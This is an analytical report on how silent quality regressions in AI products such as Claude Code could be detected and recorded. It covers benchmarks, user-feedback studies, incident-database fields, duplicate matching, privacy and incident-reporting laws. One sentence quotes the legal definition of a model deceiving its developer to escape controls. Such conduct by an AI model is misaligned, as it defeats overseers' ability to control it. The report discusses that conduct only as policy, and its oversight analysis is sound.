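| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Yes, if the pass rate fell enough | No, the API was unaffected |
| Four-day limit on the length of replies | Unlikely | No, the API was unaffected |
| Memory bug after an hour's pause | No, unless a task included the pause | No, the API was unaffected |

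Some faults, such as the length limit, end before a benchmark can detect them. If the 3% drop Anthropic measured was a fall of three percentage points from 58%, detecting it would take about 2,100 runs, or 42 days at 50 runs a day. The memory bug lasted longer, but a benchmark that starts each task in a new session and runs it without a break would never trigger it. A tracker could cover such cases by resuming some old sessions and testing in several languages, although each new condition needs its own runs.

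### What users notice and tests miss

Users try far more combinations of tasks and settings than any benchmark covers. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built on language models, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 tests and 827 other automatic checks. Over eight weeks it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked healthy. A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures. The tests caught almost none, partly because Wu excluded any fault that an automatic check caught before it could become a silent incident.

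In one incident, a formatting error filled a data file with error messages. The language model that read the file treated them as news and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a normal report. Every component had worked as its tests required. A reader could see that the report was wrong, even though it would have passed a check for on-time delivery.

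The study covers one system, and Wu designed it, ran it and classified its failures. It had a single human operator, who was also its user and read the output closely. The 70% figure is therefore unlikely to apply to a product with millions of users, most of whom don't know what the output should look like.

Wu also found that 67 of the automatic checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The problem was found because the system's developers test each new check by deliberately breaking what it is meant to protect, and one new check kept passing anyway. The operators of a public tracker could run a similar test by secretly using a weaker model or a lower effort setting for a few days. If the tracker's published score hardly changed, a steady score would be poor evidence that the real product had not gotten worse.

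Automatic graders can also overlook the faults that users point out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise faulty answers. In real conversations, a stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. A weaker model did so in 53% of cases with feedback and 26% without.

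The team then took the cases that only the revision with feedback had fixed and asked another language model to choose the better answer. This grader chose the corrected answer in only 34% of the stronger model's cases and 54% of the weaker model's. It could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases include ties as well as wrong choices.

The study's results on real conversations are less certain because a language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was poor (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The grader still preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of the stronger model's cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test whether feedback detects regressions, but their results give a company reason not to dismiss specific complaints just because an automatic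 grader doesn't flag a problem. The company can turn each reproducible complaint into a new test, which would also catch the fault if it returned.

### Whether a provider could recognise the tests

A provider could in principle give a known tester better service. A tracker that sends the same tasks from one account every day is easy to recognise, and accepting free credits from the provider would reveal the tester's account. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Single-letter prompts that ask for one token are especially conspicuous.

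Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI does this. In their paper on token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught doing it would suffer more than one that made an undisclosed update. Providers can also obstruct a test without meaning to deceive anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

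A tester can check for special treatment by running the same tasks from the known account and from accounts that the provider can't link to it. With a pass rate of 58%, the tester would need about 1,500 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Sending ordinary-looking prompts at varied times would make the unlinked accounts harder to recognise.

Testing from several accounts is useful even when the provider is honest, because companies often test changes on only some accounts. If a faulty experiment reaches 5% of accounts, a tracker with one account has a 95% chance of missing it, however many tasks it runs. The tracker would need 59 randomly assigned accounts to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Volunteers who each ran a few shared tasks could provide that coverage more cheaply than a single tester, and they could record their version, platform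 and settings with each result.

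## What an incident database would have to record

To tell a faulty build from a rumour, investigators would need a database that records the version, platform and settings behind each ordinary user's complaint, as a volunteer tester can for each result. The database would also need facts that only the maker has, such as how many sessions each build handled. Existing AI incident databases collect few of these details because they deal with harm to people or property and get much of their information from the news.

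### What each report needs

| Field | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Time of the event | Dating an old problem to the day a newspaper wrote about it |
| Time of the report | Mistaking a delay in reporting for a fall in complaints |
| Product and build | Blaming the model for a fault in one version of the harness |
| Settings | Mistaking a lower default effort for a weaker model |
| Platform | Missing a fault that affects the app but not the API |
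| Region and language | Missing a fault in one data centre or one language |
| Task type | Mistaking harder work for a worse product |
| Coded symptom | Counting "lost the plan" and "forgets everything" as different problems |
| Example or request identifier | Dismissing a true report because nobody can reproduce the fault |
| Whether the reporter had seen similar complaints | Treating readers of the same post as independent witnesses |

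Software can fill in the build, settings, platform and region when the user presses a feedback button. The user still has to say what went wrong, when it began and whether they had already read about it.

The last question could itself suggest that a problem is widespread, so it should come after the user has described the symptom. It should also cover when they saw the other complaints, since a problem that began before then can't be a nocebo effect. People misremember what they read and when, so the answers are only a rough guide.

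The database needs to record how certain each date is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting template that lets people mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Without that option, someone who remembers only "last week" might enter Monday, and enough such guesses would create a false jump in a daily chart.

The fields also need exact definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's form could mean the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped. The fix for Claude's misrouting in 2025 took twelve days to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms, so two careful people could enter different end dates for that incident.

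### A sample record

This invented record describes a fault like the Claude Code memory bug of 2026.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Event began | April 2, 2026, 14:10 UTC (known) | Software, after the user selects the bad answer |
| Report sent | April 3, 2026, 09:32 UTC | Software |
| Product and build | Coding agent, harness 4.2.1 | Software |
| Settings | High effort, two plug-ins | Software |
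| Platform | Command line, Windows | Software |
| Region and language | Denmark, English | Software |
| Task type | Fixing code, in a session resumed after 90 minutes | User and software |
| User's description | "It asked for a file I gave it this morning" | User |
| Coded symptom | Forgets earlier steps | Reviewer |
| Request identifier | R-7F3K-92QD | Software |
| Seen similar complaints? | Yes, after the problem began | User |
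| Possible duplicates | None | Database |
| Outcome | Confirmed: harness deleted earlier reasoning | Reviewer, after the inquiry |

The user probably wouldn't have mentioned the 90-minute pause, because it seems unrelated to a missing file. If most reports of forgetfulness came from resumed sessions, engineers would know where to look, but they would also need to know how common resumed sessions were among users who didn't complain.

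### What the database itself needs

Exposure counts must use the same categories as the reports, so that investigators can calculate a complaint rate for each build, platform and setting. The maker also has to keep its detailed logs for a while, because an investigation may need a count that nobody anticipated, such as the number of sessions resumed after an hour.

A dated log of the maker's changes lets investigators check whether a problem started when a change reached the user. Each entry should record when the rollout started and ended, and the share of users it reached at each stage. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a time-stamped record of model updates, fine-tuning, safety changes, tool access and approvals. For silent regressions, the log should also include changes to routing, system prompts and default settings, which caused several of the faults in Claude.

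The log must include changes that seem harmless. Claude's token-selection bug appeared after engineers removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed, and more requests were misrouted after a routine load-balancing change. If engineers logged only the changes they considered risky, both of these changes might be missing.

The database should have a file on every complaint wave that passes a set threshold, opened before anyone knows the cause. Each file should end with an outcome, such as "fault confirmed", "no fault found" or "nobody investigated". Otherwise the database will include confirmed faults but miss false alarms, which would make complaint waves look like more reliable evidence of faults than they are.

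The database should record the date of each major article, viral post or company announcement about the model, the symptom it described and roughly how many people saw it. Company announcements are included because an apology, like news coverage, can prompt people to report problems.

### Finding duplicates

One failure can enter a database several times. A user might press the feedback button and post on a forum, and a journalist might then repeat the post. Tan and colleagues note that drug reports also travel by several routes, for example from the US database into VigiBase.

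Updated versions of one report are easy to remove if they keep the same case number. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) kept only the latest version of each case. But this method misses duplicates when a patient and a doctor report the same reaction under different case numbers.

The WHO's monitoring centre developed a program called vigiMatch for such cases. In its original form, it compares two reports field by field and gives each field a weight:

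weight = log₂(chance of this result if both reports describe the same case ÷ chance if they are unrelated)

The program scores each pair of records by adding up weights for the values it compares. Agreement on a rare value adds more than agreement on a common one, disagreement subtracts from the score, and a missing value leaves it unchanged. The program flags pairs with a high enough score as suspected duplicates.

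The same method could work for AI complaints. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented figures, that 40% of reports name a certain build. Ignoring errors, two reports of the same failure would both name it 40% of the time, and two unrelated reports 16% of the time. The ratio is 2.5, so the weight, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, is 1.3.

| Comparison | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
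| Both name a build found in 40% of reports | 2.5 | +1.3 |
| Both come from a country with 0.5% of reports | 200 | +7.6 |
| Both give a symptom found in 0.2% of reports | 500 | +9.0 |
| One names the desktop app, the other the browser | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| One gives no event time | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25,000 | +14.6 |

Even with a likelihood ratio of 25,000 in favor of a match, two reports may probably not be duplicates, because 10,000 reports form about 50 million pairs. If 500 of those pairs are duplicates, a random pair has a one in 100,000 chance of being a duplicate, and the ratio raises that chance to about 20%. If both reports also gave the same hour, and only one report in 720 came from that hour, the chance would rise above 99%.

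This calculation assumes that unrelated reports agree only by coincidence. But a faulty build can give hundreds of strangers the same symptom in the same hour, and a program that merged their reports would delete the best evidence of a fault. Request identifiers solve most of this problem, because two reports with the same identifier describe the same answer, while different identifiers from different accounts usually mean separate failures. The database should keep every failure from each account and also count how many separate users reported the problem.

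### Privacy, secrecy and manipulation

A bad answer may contain a company's source code or someone's medical history. A request identifier that only the maker can resolve allows investigators to use the report without copying the conversation:

1. The maker gives each answer a random identifier and stores it with the build, server and settings.
2. The user sends the database the identifier and a description of the problem.
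3. The database asks the maker for the technical details, but not the conversation.
4. If engineers need to read the conversation, they ask the user for permission.

The maker would also have to keep the stored details until the inquiry ends, since an identifier is useless once its log is deleted. Even these limited records can threaten privacy, because a small country, an unusual plug-in and an exact time might together identify one person. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. The public version should therefore use broad categories and leave out very small groups.

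A change log could reveal which hardware a company uses or which features it is testing. Companies could handle these secrets as New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, handles them in published safety documents. Developers may remove trade secrets from those documents, but they must explain the removal where possible and keep the full version for five years. A company could also publish a cryptographic hash of each log entry, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later edited the entry. The hashes can't show that the company left an entry out.

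Rivals or bots could send thousands of false complaints. Requiring each complaint to include a valid identifier for the answer would force them to use the product first, and counting each account once would limit the damage from any one account. A determined rival could still open many accounts and report ordinary mistakes as a decline. The identifier proves that somebody received an answer, but not that the answer was bad or that the product had got worse.

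Some honest reporters won't have an identifier, for example because the program crashed before answering. The database should accept their reports but count them separately. An independent organisation should also receive the reports, or at least copies, so that a maker can't quietly delete embarrassing ones.

A long form would put many people off. Sidhu and colleagues' template has 17 required fields, including the reporter's first name and surname, although the submission date is filled in automatically. That may be reasonable for a company reporting a serious accident, but few people would fill it in to report that a chatbot forgot a file. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so discouraging people from reporting could leave many incidents unreported. A complaint form could ask three questions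 and show the user exactly what the software will add.

### What existing databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The public can submit incidents, and the database groups news reports about the same incident. By October 13, 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The OECD's incident monitor also relies on news articles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases are limited to public reports and voluntary submissions.

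Incident databases lack several basic fields. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found no fields for affected countries or sectors in AIID, and only six fields compatible with those of AIAAIC, another public database. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that AIID also lacked a field for the name of the AI application, which AIAAIC had. It proposes a shared format that adds fields for causes and severity.

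Reporting forms collect more information than the news databases do. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the European Commission's template and with proposals from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

| Database or form | Useful fields | Main gaps for silent regressions |
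|---|---|---|
| AIID | Event and report dates, harmed parties, grouped news reports | Application name, country, exposure |
| OECD monitor | News articles, which also give some record of publicity | Technical details that don't reach the news |
| OECD framework | Timeline, context of use, autonomy, harm, possible causes | More about the setting than the exact build |
| European Commission template | Start, end and detection dates, batch number, software version | Little detail about causes in the first report |
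| CSET proposal | Timeline, technical documents, frequency and severity of harm | Documents describe a model in general, not one request |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Model version, actual use, tools, certainty of dates, linked follow-ups | No separate field for the harness build, no request identifier |

The European Commission's form comes closest to identifying a build, because it includes the batch number and software version. A form that recorded only the model's name and version would have missed all three Claude Code faults of 2026, because the model itself didn't change. Sidhu and colleagues' template has a field for the number of users affected, but calculating a rate also requires the number of users who had no trouble. The template has no field for whether the reporter had seen similar complaints, and their comparison mentions none on the other forms.

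Many AI companies also invite people to report flaws through security programmes, some of which pay rewards. Sidhu and colleagues list such programmes at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others. These programmes are mostly meant for security weaknesses, so a report that a coding agent has begun to lose earlier context would seldom qualify.

Better forms alone wouldn't bring silent regressions into these databases. Most of the definitions require harm or near harm, and having to spend longer correcting an answer usually counts as neither.

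### Testing media reports against mandatory ones

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how well AIID counts track a real problem. They used self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. These reports gave them a more complete collision count than AIID's, along with mileage as a measure of exposure.

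One study collected 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), based on 565 media reports from July 2014 to February 2025. For the later years, it compared AIID's monthly count of zero to four incidents with the number of collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which reached up to 22 a month.

The two counts were weakly correlated (r = 0.123). Allowing for late media reports raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which could still be due to chance. The researchers also used rules to sort each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The kappa was 0.062, which means there was almost no agreement beyond chance.

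Sparse data explain part of this result. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each has the same 6% chance of being covered by newspapers. Even with such consistent coverage, the expected correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.37. The sources also covered different incidents, since AIID included some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74.

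The mileage data show why exposure matters. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of media-reported incidents stayed almost flat. Incidents per million miles fell, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues say this suggests that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it.

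Their broader conclusion is well supported, because a count alone can't separate higher risk from more use or more reporting. They therefore recommend that experts interpret the data using their knowledge of the industry. To demonstrate this, they read the AIID reports and identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this wasn't a blind test. They also acknowledge that these events marked changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how safely each car drove.

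No official count or equivalent of mileage exists for deepfakes. The researchers used the popularity of eight GitHub projects as a proxy for exposure and Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of publicity. With both included, their model dated the start of a lasting rise to March 2022, while the raw counts surged in 2023. There was no independent record to check which date was more accurate.

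An outsider counting AI complaints is in the same position as the deepfake researchers. The model's maker has usage data closer to California's mileage figures, but nobody requires the maker to publish that data.

### What the law requires companies to report

Four sets of rules come closest to covering silent regressions. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
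|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Rules defining "high-risk" start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
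| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Starts January 1, 2027 |

The EU defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system as one aim of the duty to report these incidents.

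The European Commission's *Article 73*, with amendments up to July 27, 2026, requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

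The provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A quick software repair can destroy evidence, but a company that saved the faulty build could repair the product and still let others examine the fault.

Article 73 will probably have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk start. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments published on EUR-Lex, postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counted incident reporting among the delayed requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the article itself.

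Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet it and includes a commitment on serious incidents. Under the third draft, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes, companies would reconstruct the chain of events and describe the outputs that contributed to the incident. These details would also be useful for investigating a silent regression, but a company has to supply them only after a serious incident.

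California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that involves specific dangers, such as help with making weapons, and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

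Cal OES provides a confidential portal where companies and members of the public can report these incidents (*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

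The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires incident reports to include the date, the reason the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It does not require data on the build, settings, platform or exposure. It exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2028.

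An ordinary loss of quality, such as a chatbot giving worse answers or a coding agent forgetting its plan, meets none of these thresholds by itself. If an update made a medical system less accurate and a patient suffered serious harm as a result, the EU definition could apply. But the reportable incident would be the patient's injury, and the same loss of accuracy would go unreported if nobody were harmed.

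The RAISE Act also requires a transparency report when a company releases a "substantially modified" frontier model. The report must cover topics such as intended uses, supported languages and, for large developers, catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to compare the model's quality with the previous version's. Changes to routing or a harness would probably not count as modifying the model.

### Who should hold what

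The maker should keep the logs that link each request to its conversation, account, build and server. It already needs much of this information to run the product, and a complete copy elsewhere would give thieves another target. An independent organisation could hold the complaints and request identifiers, and publish grouped counts and the outcomes of inquiries.

Auditors could check the maker's answers against random samples of both complaints and ordinary requests. They should draw the samples themselves rather than let the maker choose them. If an unlogged change reached 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that it reached, and that request's build or server label might not match the change log.

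This check depends on records that the company writes. Auditors could partly verify those records by sending requests from ordinary accounts and later asking for the matching entries. A missing entry or a wrong time would show that the logs were unreliable, but auditors would still have trouble proving that a server label was false.

Regulators should hold the change log or be able to get it quickly, and they should have the power to demand exposure counts during an inquiry. They rarely need the conversations themselves. The EU's AI Office now has some of the necessary powers over AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order access to a system, demand explanations and require a company to keep data. But it may use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, so it has no grounds to demand anything when a fall in quality breaks no rule in the Act.

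### The case against mandatory reporting of quality loss

Most silent regressions waste time and money without causing serious or lasting harm. Customers can complain, ask for a refund or switch to a competitor. Drug regulators usually give reports that a medicine didn't work lower priority than reports of harm.

A legal duty would also need a definition of lower quality. When Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default effort, the product became faster but slightly less capable, and some customers might have preferred that. Almost any update will make some answers worse. A company would have to know which tasks count, how large a decline matters and how long it must last.

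Frequent releases would produce many false reports. Fifteen version numbers in ten days is about 550 a year. A company that tested each version with a 5% chance of a false alarm would have to report about 27 declines a year that never happened. A stricter test would reduce that number but miss more real faults.

Mandatory reporting could discourage companies from looking for regressions, because the company that tests most carefully would have the most to report, and one that tests little could truthfully deny knowing of any problem. Lawyers might also delay or shorten the detailed engineering accounts that companies now publish voluntarily. A public list of suspected declines would add publicity and bring in more complaints about the listed products.

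There are good arguments on the other side. Customers can't easily switch because of a decline they can't confirm, and the Claude Code complaints went on for about seven weeks before Anthropic published a full explanation. Sidhu and colleagues also describe the argument that harms too small to matter individually can add up to a severe one. If a million programmers each lost ten minutes, they would lose about 167,000 hours in total.

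A narrower duty would avoid most of the objections. Large AI companies could be required to keep a complete change log and exposure counts for a fixed period, and to hand them to a regulator when complaints passed a threshold set in advance. They wouldn't have to decide whether each update had lowered quality or report every suspected decline. But a fault that affects a small group, or that users rarely notice, might never draw enough complaints to reach the threshold.
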